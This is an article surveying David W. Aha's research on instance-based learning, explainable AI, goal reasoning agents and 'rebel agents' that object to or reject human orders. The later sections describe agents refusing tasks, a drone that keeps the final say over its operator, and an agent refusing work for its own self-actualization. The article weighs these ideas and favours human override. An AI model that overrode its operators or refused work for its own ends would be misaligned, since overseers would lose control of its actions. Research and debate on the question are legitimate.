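# David W. Aha on Goal Reasoning and AI Agents That Justifiably Disobey

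## Aha's career, early machine learning and explainable AI

David W. Aha is a computer scientist who directs the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI), a branch of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, DC. His early work was in machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data. He later turned to explainable AI, the effort to make an AI system's models and decisions understandable to people, and to goal reasoning, in which a program or robot deliberates about its own goals and may change them. He and Alexandra Coman have argued that some of these systems should be able to object to a human's orders, or even reject them.

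In this field, an *agent* is a program or robot that senses its surroundings, decides and acts. The *operator* is the human who gives the agent its goals and may supervise it. The *planner* is the part of the agent that finds a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. When the Navy sends an unmanned underwater vehicle to survey a stretch of seabed, the person who assigns the survey is the operator, the vehicle with its software is the agent, and the planner works out the route. Researchers in classical planning assume that the goal stays the same until the operator changes it.

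That assumption is hard to keep under water. Aha (2018) explained in *Goal Reasoning* that an underwater vehicle may be out of contact with its operator for weeks. Its sonar gives a poor picture of its surroundings, and it has to cope with fishing nets, currents, mines and other vessels. Nobody can specify in advance the right goal for every situation it might meet. In 2010 the Navy lost four such vehicles, together worth a million dollars, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search. So Aha's group built agents that can pick a new goal when the operator is out of reach. An operator who is within reach may still be mistaken. The agent may know something the operator doesn't, for instance that the plan is going to fail or that somebody is in danger, and Aha argued that it should then be able to object.

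### From Irvine to the Navy

Aha received two computer science degrees from Syracuse University, in 1983 and 1985, and a doctorate from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) in 1990. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *A study of instance-based algorithms for supervised learning tasks* (Aha, 1990), he recalled arriving with plans to work on parallel logic programming. His adviser, Dennis Kibler, steered him towards something that sounded like "machine earning". After his doctorate, Aha held a fellowship at the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

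Aha joined NRL in 1992, according to the biography accompanying his article for I-DISC, Lehigh University's data-science institute. An older profile, UMBC ebiquity's *David Aha*, describes him as leading a group there that built decision aids. From 2007 to 2019 he led the Adaptive Systems Section of NCARAI, which works on machine learning and autonomous vehicles. He has since directed the whole centre, which dates from 1981, according to the Naval Research Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence* page. *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI (RaD-AI)* (Mirsky, 2025) still listed him at NCARAI in December 2025, as a co-organiser of that workshop. He has also led or co-led the evaluation teams for four programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency, including one on explainable AI. In 2017 he gave the Engelmore lecture of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial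 Intelligence, on goal reasoning.

### Classifying by stored examples

The dissertation and its best-known offshoot, *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991), deal with supervised learning, in which a program receives examples with known answers and has to predict the answer for a new case. Most methods reduce the examples to something general, such as a set of rules or a decision tree (a branching series of questions). In instance-based learning, the program instead keeps examples and compares each new case with them.

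The simplest version, IB1, measures the similarity of two cases x and y, each described by n attributes, as

Similarity(x, y) = −√( f(x₁, y₁) + f(x₂, y₂) + … + f(xₙ, yₙ) )

For a numeric attribute, f is the squared difference between the two values. For a yes/no or symbolic attribute, f is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. IB1 first rescales every attribute, so that none dominates just because its units produce large numbers, and it treats a missing value as being as different as possible from the one present. It then assigns the new case the class of its most similar stored example.

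An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that ages run from 30 to 80 and blood sugar from 80 to 180, and that IB1 rescales both to run from 0 to 1. A new patient, aged 65 with a blood sugar of 130, becomes the point (0.7, 0.5). IB1 has three patients in store:

| Patient | Age | Blood sugar | Rescaled | Diagnosis | Distance from new patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | (0.2, 0.1) | healthy | √(0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.64 |
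| B | 70 | 150 | (0.8, 0.7) | heart disease | √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 |
| C | 60 | 100 | (0.6, 0.2) | healthy | √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32 |

Similarity is the negative of the distance, so B, at −0.22, is the most similar, and IB1 predicts heart disease. IB1 then receives the true diagnosis and stores the new patient, whether or not the prediction was right.

For cases with two attributes, Aha and colleagues proved how many training examples are sufficient. Let k be √2/ε, rounded up. With more than (k²/γ) · ln(k²/δ) random examples, one can say with confidence 1 − δ that all but a share γ of new cases will have a stored example within distance ε. Setting ε and γ to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 gives about 19,000 examples. This worst-case figure is very loose. In their experiments they trained on 200 to 350 examples, with many more attributes. The proof also shows that, apart from the share γ, IB1 makes mistakes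 only in a narrow band along the boundary between classes, so examples from deep inside a class contribute little to its accuracy.

IB2 uses this by storing a new example only if it misclassifies that example. It discards the new patient's record if the patient does have heart disease and keeps it if the patient is healthy, because the boundary must then be nearby. In predicting the party of US House members from their 1984 votes, IB2 kept 11.1% of the examples and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

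IB2 is sensitive to noise, meaning wrong values in the data. It almost always misclassifies a corrupted example and therefore stores it, which makes later predictions less accurate. In one artificial test, each attribute value had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. IB2 kept 76 of the 250 examples, and 20 of those were corrupt.

IB3 tests stored examples before relying on them. Like IB2, it stores the examples it misclassifies, but it also records how often each stored example has classified later cases correctly. After each new case, it updates the records of all stored examples at least as similar to the case as the one that decided the prediction. It then compares each example's accuracy with the frequency of its class, because an example from a class that makes up 90% of the data can be right 90% of the time simply because the class is common.

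Both figures come with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values that narrows as evidence builds up. If the whole interval for accuracy lies above the interval for class frequency, IB3 accepts the example and uses it to classify. If it lies wholly below, IB3 deletes the example. While the intervals overlap, IB3 postpones the decision. It is designed to require more confidence to accept an example (90%) than to delete one (75%). In tests, IB3 needed 120 training cases to accept one example, even though that example ended up 46% accurate in a class with a frequency of 12%. On the corrupted data above, IB3 classified with 25 stored examples, none of them corrupt.

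The authors ran all three on six datasets, next to C4, a decision-tree program by Ross Quinlan. The figures are average percentages of correct predictions over 50 trials, with the percentage of training examples that each algorithm kept in brackets:

| Dataset | IB1 | IB2 | IB3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting | 91.8 (100) | 90.9 (11.1) | 91.6 (7.4) | 95.5 |
| Primary tumour | 34.7 (100) | 32.9 (71.3) | 38.6 (16.4) | 37.8 |
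| LED display (noisy) | 70.5 (100) | 62.4 (41.5) | 71.7 (28.7) | 68.3 |
| Waveform (noisy) | 75.2 (100) | 69.6 (32.5) | 73.8 (14.6) | 70.7 |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7 (100) | 71.4 (30.4) | 78.0 (7.7) | 75.5 |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7 (100) | 55.9 (36.0) | 80.5 (7.5) | 78.2 |

The most striking result is in the Hungarian row, where IB3 gained more than 20 points over IB1 while keeping about one example in thirteen. C4 did clearly better on the voting data, where simple yes/no splits fit the problem. Irrelevant attributes drastically slow IB3's learning, and it cannot tell bad data from a genuine but rare kind of case. The method has still lasted. The documentation for *IBk*, the nearest-neighbour classifier in the Weka machine-learning toolkit, cites the 1991 paper as its reference.

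### Case-based reasoning and the UCI repository

These algorithms belong to a wider family called case-based reasoning. A case-based reasoner solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past one and adapting its solution. For example, a program that plans ship repairs might retrieve last year's repair of a similar pump, swap in a different valve and drop a step that no longer applies. Instance-based learning needs no adaptation because the solution is only a class label, which IB1 copies unchanged. Aha and colleagues presented this narrowness as a virtue, arguing that researchers would struggle to say what the more elaborate methods could and could not do until they understood the simple version precisely. Aha remained interested in case-based reasoning at NRL, where his group used a case-based method to recognise what hostile aircraft were doing in simulated air combat.

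As a graduate student, Aha also launched the UCI repository of machine learning databases. His CV lists him as its organiser from 1987 to 1990. The repository is a public collection of datasets that researchers use to train and compare learning algorithms. Anyone can use it to make comparisons like the one in the table above, running several algorithms on the same data, and others can repeat the test.

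Such a table ranks algorithms by accuracy, though, which doesn't measure comprehensibility, meaning people's ability to check and use what the program has learned. The 1991 paper openly drops comprehensibility from its list of performance measures. Nearly thirty years later, Aha was helping to run workshops on it.

### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) usually requires a system to give its users insight into its models and decisions. *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)* (Magazzeni, 2018), a call for papers for a workshop that Aha co-organised, added that this insight should improve the user's performance on a related task. In its example, a delivery drone explains to its remote operator why it is operating normally and when it will deviate, for instance to avoid setting a fragile package down somewhere unsafe. An operator who knows this can manage several drones at once.

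The workshops took place at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The first was in 2017, and its web page was on Aha's own site. One submission, *Explainable AI* (2017), used the reading list posted there as a sample to test whether the field was drawing too little on the social sciences. Aha later argued similarly that AI researchers need social scientists to help design and evaluate explanations. His co-organisers were Trevor Darrell, Patrick Doherty and Daniele Magazzeni in Stockholm in 2018, and Tim Miller, Rosina Weber and Magazzeni in Macau in 2019. According to *Report on the 2019 International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, Weber and Magazzeni, 2020), the Macau workshop drew more than 160 registered attendees and was the largest at the conference. Ofra Amir joined Aha and his 2019 co-organisers for the 2020 workshop, which was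 delayed to January 2021 by the pandemic. The series has continued into 2026 under other organisers.

Its scope was broad from early on, reflecting a view that Aha has stated bluntly. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, published on ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018) workshop page, he observed that all 11 projects in DARPA's XAI programme focused on machine learning, so it "could have been called XML rather than XAI". Miller (2019), in *CFP*, the call for the Macau workshop, stated explicitly that systems need to be explained however they acquired their models, including when people wrote the models by hand.

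Hand-written planners also need explaining, even though anyone can read their rules. The operator is rarely the person who wrote the rules, and the planner searches through a great many combinations of them to produce a plan. Someone who has read every rule may still not know why the vehicle went north, or why the planner found no solution. Learned models pose a harder technical problem because nobody wrote down reasons that an explanation could draw on. The 2018 call singled out deep learning (many-layered neural networks) for this reason. But Aha seems to be right that the operator's need is the same in both cases.

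Aha asked more of agents that choose their own goals. He wrote that such an agent must explain its models, its reasoning and the outcomes it expects, so that its human teammates can calibrate their trust in it. He cited a study by Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen in which an interface that showed an agent's reasoning could increase operators' trust. That result is encouraging but doesn't fully meet the aim, because calibrated trust should also fall when the agent is wrong. The need for explanation is greater when an agent refuses an order.

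A program that reasons from stored cases can readily explain a prediction by pointing to a precedent. In the worked example, the program can explain why it predicted heart disease by citing patient B, who was 70, had a blood sugar of 150 and had heart disease. A doctor can look up B's record and dispute the likeness. Aha and colleagues cited evidence that experts in some fields also reason by comparing new cases with old ones.

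Still, the precedent is only a partial explanation. It doesn't explain why age and blood sugar should matter to the heart, and IB1 has no such reason, since it weights every attribute equally by default. The precedent also doesn't show how easily the prediction could have changed. If the new patient's blood sugar had been 120 instead of 130, the nearest neighbour would have been C, and the prediction "healthy". IB3 also deletes some examples as it learns, so those can't be shown. An operator who hears only that a similar plan worked last time is in much the same position as the doctor, and would still have to ask what made the two situations alike.

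## Goal reasoning: agents that change their own goals

In the 2018 article based on his Engelmore lecture, Aha defined goal reasoning as a continual process of working out which goal to pursue and whether to keep pursuing it. This differs from planning, which is working out how to reach a goal.

Aha recommended goal reasoning only when the operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can write a complete table that assigns a goal to every situation. An operator who was always available could change the goal, and an agent with a complete table could look it up. Aha writes the table as a function F: S → G, from the set of situations S to the set of goals G. For the Navy's underwater vehicles, S is too large for anyone to complete the table.

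### Goal-driven autonomy in four steps

Aha's group began with a simple model called goal-driven autonomy (GDA). *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced it together with ARTUE, an agent tested in a Navy training simulation. Héctor Muñoz-Avila of Lehigh University worked with Aha on later versions. Aha also credits Michael Cox, whose earlier agent combined planning, acting and generating goals.

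A GDA agent starts with a goal from the operator. Its planner uses that goal, the current state and a model of the environment to produce a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and a sequence of expectations χ₁, χ₂, …, χₙ, where χᵢ describes the state that should follow action aᵢ. After each action, the agent goes through up to four steps. The last column of the table shows these steps in a test where an underwater vehicle picks up an unexpected sonar ping.

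| Step | Input | Output | In the underwater test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | The observations after an action, and the expectation for it | A discrepancy, if the two don't match | A ping that the survey plan did not predict |
| Explanation | The discrepancy, and the states before and after the action | A likely cause | A hostile vessel is within range |
| Goal formulation | The discrepancy, the explanation and the current state | A new goal | Reach a safe point |
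| Goal management | The new goal and all pending goals | The goal that goes to the planner next | Retreat, because it has a higher priority than the survey |

An agent that only replans would look for another way to finish the survey. A GDA agent can set the survey aside.

Designers choose the algorithm for each step of the model and also have to supply a lot of knowledge. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha pointed out in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* that this knowledge includes what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. They proposed a version that uses case-based reasoning to learn such knowledge and store it as cases.

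### An interrupted survey

In the underwater test, the group gave the vehicle three goals: reach a starting point, survey a region as if looking for mines, and return to the launch point. Partway through, the vehicle detected engine noise. Its plan had not predicted the noise, so this counted as a discrepancy. The agent explained it as another vessel within range, set no new goal, and continued the survey.

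If the vessel also sends sonar pings, the agent infers that it is hostile and searching for the vehicle. The vehicle retreats to the safe point and circles there. When the pings stop, the agent concludes that the hostile vessel has gone, and the vehicle returns to finish the survey. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the agent's model, since a hostile vessel that stopped pinging and waited would also be silent.

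The agent also has to avoid false alarms. Currents push a vehicle around, so its position never exactly matches a prediction. The group's planner therefore predicts a range of acceptable values for each action, and only a reading outside the range counts as a discrepancy.

The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials, which varied the vessel's behaviour and route at random. The group then held six trials in the Chesapeake Bay with a real 19-kilogram vehicle, which ran the goal reasoning software on a single-core processor. The vehicle responded correctly in all six, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one.

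Even in the bay, the other vessel existed only in software. The trials tested the agent's reasoning and its control of the vehicle, but not whether it could pick out a ping from real underwater noise. All six trials succeeded, but at 95% confidence, that rules out only failure rates above about 39%. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who reported the tests in detail, called the work preliminary and the scenario notional.

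It is also unclear how far the agent "chose" to retreat. The designers had decided that retreat was the right response to pings, and they wrote the rule that produced the goal and its priority. Roberts, Vattam and colleagues argued in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (2014) that an agent which applies a ready-made rule has not deliberated, and that agency grows with the number and kind of decisions it must work out for itself. By that standard, the designers chose the retreat, and the agent recognised when to retreat and planned how to do it.

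Another agent from the group, M-ARTUE, relies less on such rules. It scores every possible goal on three general criteria (social, exploration and opportunity) and weights each criterion by how urgent the matching need is. In a preliminary study, it did about as well as agents with domain-specific rules. M-ARTUE arguably chooses its own goals more than those agents do, though its designers still picked the criteria.

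### The Goal Lifecycle

GDA doesn't represent constraints on a goal, such as a deadline, or the relation between a goal and the tasks that achieve it. It also has no procedure for suspending or revising a goal when the agent can't carry out the plan. Roberts and colleagues proposed the Goal Lifecycle to fill these gaps.

In the Lifecycle, each goal has a set of constraints and passes through a series of stages. The agent *formulates* the goal with its initial constraints, *selects* it for pursuit, *expands* it into one or more possible plans, *commits* to one of them and *dispatches* that plan for execution. At each stage, the agent narrows the ways it might still achieve the goal.

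The larger addition is a choice of responses when something goes wrong. Suppose that a current pushes a vehicle off its expected path to a waypoint. The agent may:

- widen its expectations, so that it ignores further drift of this size;
- repair the plan, for example by allowing more time;
- make a new plan from scratch, if there is an obstacle in the way;
- defer the goal until conditions improve;
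- drop the goal in favour of a new one.

So changing the goal is only one option among several, and often not the first to try.

Aha's group used the Lifecycle in a simulated disaster-response mission, where two vehicles had to survey an airport and two office buildings in search of a VIP. The controller, GRIM, measured progress by a single number, the length of the search pattern still to be covered. Each survey had a limit on how large this number could be at a given time. GRIM compared plans with one or two vehicles at normal or high speed, committed to one, and responded when progress fell behind the worst case the plan allowed for. GRIM completed fewer goals in tests with some of these responses removed. The single measure makes GRIM's decisions easier to explain to an operator.

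### Air combat

The group's most striking numbers come from simulated long-range air combat, where opposing aircraft start more than 100 kilometres apart. The group's tactical battle manager (TBM) controls uncrewed wingmen for a human pilot. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the current situation satisfies each of several desires, such as staying safe or disrupting the enemy's movements. A goal is a set of preferred scores. The TBM monitors for seven kinds of discrepancy, including an incoming missile, low fuel and an unexpectedly good target, and uses a set of rules to determine whether any of them requires a new goal. The pilot can also order a change of goal.

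The group ran 200 four-against-four trials for each opponent, playing each of 100 random starting positions twice, with the sides swapped the second time. A trial ended when one team had lost all its aircraft or after 20 minutes.

| Opponent | TBM wins | TBM losses | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPR, an agent written with the help of former fighter pilots | 165 | 5 | 30 |
| TBM with every component simplified | 127 | 50 | 23 |

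The result against RIPR is lopsided, but it doesn't isolate the effect of goal reasoning, because the two programs differ in many other ways, such as the TBM's learned models of missile ranges. The group also ran a more informative comparison, testing the full TBM against versions of itself with one component simplified at a time, including the goal manager. The full TBM won at least 58% more trials than it lost against every version, which suggests that goal management contributed. In separate simulations, fighter pilots led teams of one to three TBM-controlled aircraft and reported that the TBM reduced their workload.

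All of this work, including the opponent RIPR, dates from 2018 or earlier. The results are evidence that changing goals helped the TBM in these scenarios, but not that the TBM would beat a current system.

### Work since 2018

Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, addressed a weakness of the underwater agent, which picked one goal at a time without estimating the resources it would need. The agent might inspect a passing ship and then lack the power to finish its survey. Their new model chooses a whole sequence of goals for a team of vehicles, much as a runner in an orienteering race who can't reach every checkpoint in time chooses the most rewarding ones and their order. None of the four methods they tried was better than the two baselines on both reward and risk, though one was less risky than either baseline.

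Goal reasoning researchers have also met at a series of workshops since 2010. Aha chaired the third, in Baltimore in December 2013, and wrote in the preface to its papers that goal reasoning had no mature applications yet. The tenth, the Goal Reasoning Workshop (2025) in Atlanta, focused on "decision-maker alignment", which means understanding the decisions of individual people and reproducing them in a machine. Its organisers listed several reasons for not leaving all objectives to humans, including lost contact, which Aha's article also mentions, and the possibility that operators may not be trusted to give safe objectives. The workshop's *Call for papers* included refusal to follow human guidance as a topic, but excluded work on aligning language models for tasks such as question answering.

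Some newer work considers agents whose goals stop making sense altogether. In *La VIDA*, Addison proposed an agent that would then find new goals that are broadly useful, suit its existing skills and respect societal norms.

Aha's latest contribution is *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, October 2026), which uses one planner both to formulate goals and to work out how to reach them. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until only directly executable actions are left. It follows recipes, called methods, that designers write in advance.

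In their simulated tsunami rescue, a boat with room for two survivors works down a list:

1. If the boat is full, take the survivors to the base.
2. If it knows where a survivor is, rescue the nearest one.
3. If someone turns out to be missing on arrival at the base, go back and search.
4. Otherwise, survey the coasts of the islands.

The first entry whose condition holds supplies the new goal. The third entry exists because waves sometimes wash survivors overboard. Rizzo and colleagues measured its value by comparing this boat with one that lacked the entry, over batches of 100 simulations. With unlimited time, the boat that went back saved many more people once waves covered at least 10% of the grid, though it took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two boats saved almost the same share of people, and going back helped slightly only in the roughest water. So a goal that is clearly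 useful when there is plenty of time may be worth little under a deadline. The comparison also measures only the benefit of adding a goal written by the designers, so it doesn't show that an agent can come up with a good goal by itself.

In a second simulation, two aircraft surveyed 15 areas, and a central controller could reassign a goal that one aircraft gave up. As communication became less reliable, the aircraft covered less ground and the controller reassigned fewer goals. Rizzo and colleagues concluded that agents would cope better if they divided goals among themselves.

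### Is this just planning?

Using a single planner for both jobs brings Aha's work closer to that of some of its critics. In their 2017 paper *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml argued that goal reasoning needs no separate component, because planners working at several levels of abstraction can do the same job. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha had found that a planner with a goal reasoner did better in a strategy game than one that planned once or kept replanning for the original goal. Paredes and Ruml suspected that the planner in that comparison was too weak.

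They recreated the game's three scenarios in a small grid called Harvester World. A harvester earns 50 points for each delivery of food to its base. It loses 1 point per move and 10 points for sharing a square with an enemy. It can't see distant food or enemies.

Before each move, their planner samples complete worlds that fit what the agent knows. It finds the best plan in each, averages the values and takes the move with the best average. No component formulates or manages goals, but the behaviour looks much like that of an agent that has one. In one test, a harvester on its way to food at square 7 came across food at square 4 and turned back with it. If the base is at square 0, that delivery needs four more moves instead of ten. In other tests, the harvester took a defender along before any enemy had appeared, and gave up on food that turned out to be walled off.

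The evidence is thin. Paredes and Ruml ran one instance each of two scenarios and ten of the third, gave the planner an accurate model of how the enemy moves, and did not run ARTUE on the same problems. They accepted that such problems may require goal reasoning and disputed only that it needs its own module. For very large problems, they expected to need several planners, with a high-level planner's actions serving as goals for a lower-level one.

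Aha conceded much of this. He wrote that goal reasoning is closely related to research on planners that receive new goals while running or must choose between conflicting ones. He also accepted that it can be seen as a way of monitoring plans, and said the Goal Lifecycle borrows heavily from models of planning. The rescue boat goes further because a plan produces its goals, which is close to what Paredes and Ruml had sketched.

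They seem to be right that the early experiments don't establish the need for a separate module, but a stronger planner doesn't remove the problem that led Aha to goal reasoning. In Harvester World, the designers assigned a value to everything in advance. For a Navy vehicle, somebody would have to decide how many finished surveys a lost vehicle is worth. GDA designers make the same kind of judgement when they rank retreat above survey. A reward function covers more situations than a list of rules because the planner can use it to calculate the value of a situation that nobody foresaw, but that value can be wrong.

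### Guarantees and their limits

A mistake of this kind matters more when no operator is there to catch it. Aha warned that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". Most of these agents depart from their orders only when the operator is unavailable, and even then they are supposed to stay within the operator's intent. Rebel agents are an exception, since they may object while the operator is present. Aha called for guarantees that an agent will act correctly both under direct oversight and on its own. Such guarantees are hard to give because designers can't predict every situation, and harder still if the agent keeps learning new models of its environment.

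One approach is to give the agent fixed prohibitions. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested planning agents with built-in directives, such as staying out of danger zones, and found that the agents never violated them.

The disaster-response project aimed to prove mathematically that its vehicles would behave as specified. It wrote the specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always hold or must eventually happen. A specification might require that an aircraft always keeps enough fuel to return and eventually visits every region. A program treats the task as a game between the vehicle and its environment, and searches for a controller that meets the specification whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. Any controller it finds is correct by construction. If none exists, the program reports an error to the goal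 reasoner.

The proof holds only while those assumptions do. If the specification assumes that the wind stays below a certain strength, the proof doesn't cover stronger winds. The method also becomes impractical for large teams, because the computation grows too quickly with the number of goals. Aha's group therefore had the goal reasoner assign missions first, and then generated a controller for each vehicle. As a result, the guarantee covers how a vehicle carries out its goal but not whether the goal was the right one. For example, if the goal reasoner sends an aircraft to the airport when the survivors are in the office buildings, the controller will still survey the airport.

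## Rebel agents: what counts as justified disobedience

An operator, like a goal reasoner, can choose the wrong goal, and an operator who is present may insist on it. Rebel agents are meant for this situation. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, defined a *rebel agent* as an AI agent that can object to or reject the goals or plans that others assign to it, or challenge their general attitudes or behaviour. The *interactor* is the human or artificial agent it rebels against, such as a commander, an operator or a teammate. "Rebellion" here covers anything from reluctance to outright refusal. A rebel agent cooperates by default and usually shares at least some of the interactor's goals.

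*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) gives a good example. A robot is helping a person carry a large package through a warehouse. The person is walking backwards, and the robot sees an obstacle behind them. It stops and warns the person, even though its goal is still to deliver the package.

### From game characters to robots

In 2014, Coman and Muñoz-Avila coined the term "rebel agent" for computer game characters whose motivations can clash with a player's orders. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of a player ordering a character to steal an item even though the game defines that character as good and law-abiding. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original definition, which says the agent may refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan that conflicts with "its own motivation". In a game, such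 a conflict is enough to justify refusal, because refusing makes the character believable.

Aha and Coman, who was then a postdoctoral fellow at NRL, extended the idea to AI agents in general and added a framework of types, stages and factors. They introduced the framework through seven episodes in the life of a character called Cara. In one, she is a toddler who says no to her parents. In another, she is an engineer who refuses to continue a project until her supervisor delays the release to fix a dangerous flaw. They then supposed that "Cara" stood for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent" and asked whether rebellion is always less welcome when the rebel is artificial.

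That same year, Coman, Benjamin Johnson, Gordon Briggs and Aha published *Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion* in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. Briggs had already worked with Matthias Scheutz on robots that reject orders. Another paper by Coman and Aha, which the reading list *Key Publications* also dates to 2017, discussed the social awareness of rebel agents and their use of "counternarratives".

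*AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) combines the framework with these social abilities and discusses the risks and benefits of rebellion. The purposes it lists include ethics, safety, carrying out a task correctly and supporting diverse points of view. According to *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021), Coman and Aha's three scenarios featured a furniture-moving robot, a personal assistant and an observer on a hiring committee. A clash with the agent's own motivation is a much weaker reason to refuse in these settings than in a game.

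### Types, stages and factors

The 2017 framework classifies a rebellion along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | The robot in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Explicit: the agent objects openly. Implicit: it expresses a different view without directly refusing or criticising anything. | Explicit, because it stops and gives a warning |
| Focus | Inward: the dispute is about the agent's own behaviour. Outward: the agent objects to the interactor's behaviour. | Both, because it stops moving and also warns the person not to step back |
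| Initiation | Reactive: the interactor starts the exchange, for example with a request. Proactive: the agent starts it. | Proactive, because the robot speaks up unprompted |

Aha and Coman call inward, reactive rebellion *non-compliance*, and inward, proactive rebellion *non-conformity*. The robot's stop is inward and proactive, so it should count as non-conformity, but it doesn't fit their description of non-conformity well. They describe it as refusing to change one's behaviour to fit in, as when Cara contradicts a majority that has given a wrong answer. Boggs and colleagues also distinguish reactive from proactive differently, counting a rebellion as reactive if it happens after the interactor has issued a goal. By that test the robot's stop is reactive, since it already had the order to carry the package. If the person answers "keep going" and the robot still refuses, that is clearly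 non-compliance. The categories are useful for comparing cases, but the boundaries between them are unclear.

A rebellion also has four stages, though they can overlap and some may be missing. In *pre-rebellion*, the robot watches its surroundings and notices the obstacle. In *rebellion deliberation*, it weighs the reasons for and against objecting. In *rebellion execution*, it stops and warns the person. In *post-rebellion*, it responds to the person's reaction by repeating or dropping its objection, and tries to repair any loss of trust.

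Designers have to decide what triggers the move from deliberation to execution. Aha and Coman mention a simple threshold, such as rebelling when a "discontent" score exceeds 5, and single events that are enough to trigger rebellion. Designers can also use a list of conditions. Briggs and Scheutz gave their robots five: whether the robot knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, has an obligation to the person giving the instruction, and would break any norm by doing it. The warehouse robot also has to predict whether someone will trip.

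In deliberation, *motivating factors* supply the basic drive to rebel, and *supporting factors* help determine whether and how the agent acts on it. For the robot, the motivating factor is the person's safety. One supporting factor is efficacy, the expectation that the rebellion will work. This expectation is high here because the robot is holding the other end of the package. The 2018 version, as Slavkovik and colleagues summarise it, also includes *inhibiting* factors. A heavy load might be one, if a sudden stop could make the person drop it. Some factors can play more than one role. Distrust of an operator might be the reason for an objection or merely make one more likely.

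### The argument for objecting

Aha and Coman's case for rebel agents comes down to a short argument:

1. The agent may know something that the operator doesn't.
2. Obeying may then endanger somebody, break an ethical rule or defeat the operator's own aim.
3. So the agent should be able to object.

The first premise is easy to accept. Aha and Coman wrote that rebellion usually stems from a difference in information. The information may be an objective fact, like the obstacle, or something subjective, like the agent's own motivation. Operators can also miss things because they are busy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite experiments by Gartenberg and others in which people controlling several drones at once often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted.

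The second premise holds in the warehouse and in many similar cases. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) lists further reasons to rebel, some of which don't depend on anyone's ignorance. For example, a robot ordered by its supervisor to map a building may decline a teammate's request to help move an obstacle. Even if everyone knows all the facts, the robot can't serve both people at once.

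The conclusion is modest and fairly safe, because a mistaken objection delays the person by only a few seconds. But the delays add up if the robot objects all the time, and Slavkovik and colleagues warn that a machine that questions every command would be inefficient. So the agent also needs some skill in judging when an objection is worth making.

### Who has the last word?

The definition of a rebel agent covers both objecting and rejecting, but the argument supports objecting much better. Once the robot has told the person that there is a pallet behind them, the person knows what the robot knows. If the person replies, "I've seen it, I'm going to step round it", the first premise no longer holds, and the robot has lost its reason to refuse.

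Boggs and colleagues describe a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz in which a person tells a small humanoid robot to walk off a ledge. The robot refuses because doing so would be unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot accepts the order.

An agent needs a further reason to override its operator. There may be no time to talk, which is why the warehouse robot stops first and explains afterwards. The operator may be out of contact or may intend harm. Other people may be in danger without having agreed to the risk. A brief stop is also much easier to justify than most overrides because the operator can quickly undo it.

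Researchers disagree about who should decide in the end. In a simulation by Boggs and colleagues, a drone that objects to spraying herbicide near endangered plants has the final say, even if its operator rejects the objection. Slavkovik and colleagues consider it irresponsible to deny people the last word in at least some situations. They would let the answer depend on the reason for the refusal:

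| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

By this scheme, the person carrying the package could insist on walking on towards a pallet, but not towards a colleague kneeling on the floor. That seems right, since the colleague hasn't accepted the risk. But the second row conflicts with Slavkovik and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that a blind person should have no power to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car. They would also let users override ethical refusals if the users argue the point with the machine and accept liability. One of their own examples is an assistant that refuses to send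 phishing emails, and a fraudster would presumably be willing to accept liability.

Aha's more recent work leans towards human control. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo endorsed three requirements from Reuth Mirsky, a researcher on intelligent disobedience: a disobedient agent should be transparent about its reasons, have justifiable ones and let the user override it. They left building such an agent to future work.

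### Self-actualization, social justice and deception

Aha and Coman's list of possible motives extends beyond safety. Under *self-actualization*, an agent could object to a task that doesn't suit its strengths or teach it anything valuable. The first objection fits the argument, because a robot that says "the other robot is better at this" is giving the operator useful information. But a robot that refuses because it would learn nothing is putting its own development ahead of the operator's aim. Its learning may benefit the operator later, but the operator should decide whether that benefit is worth it.

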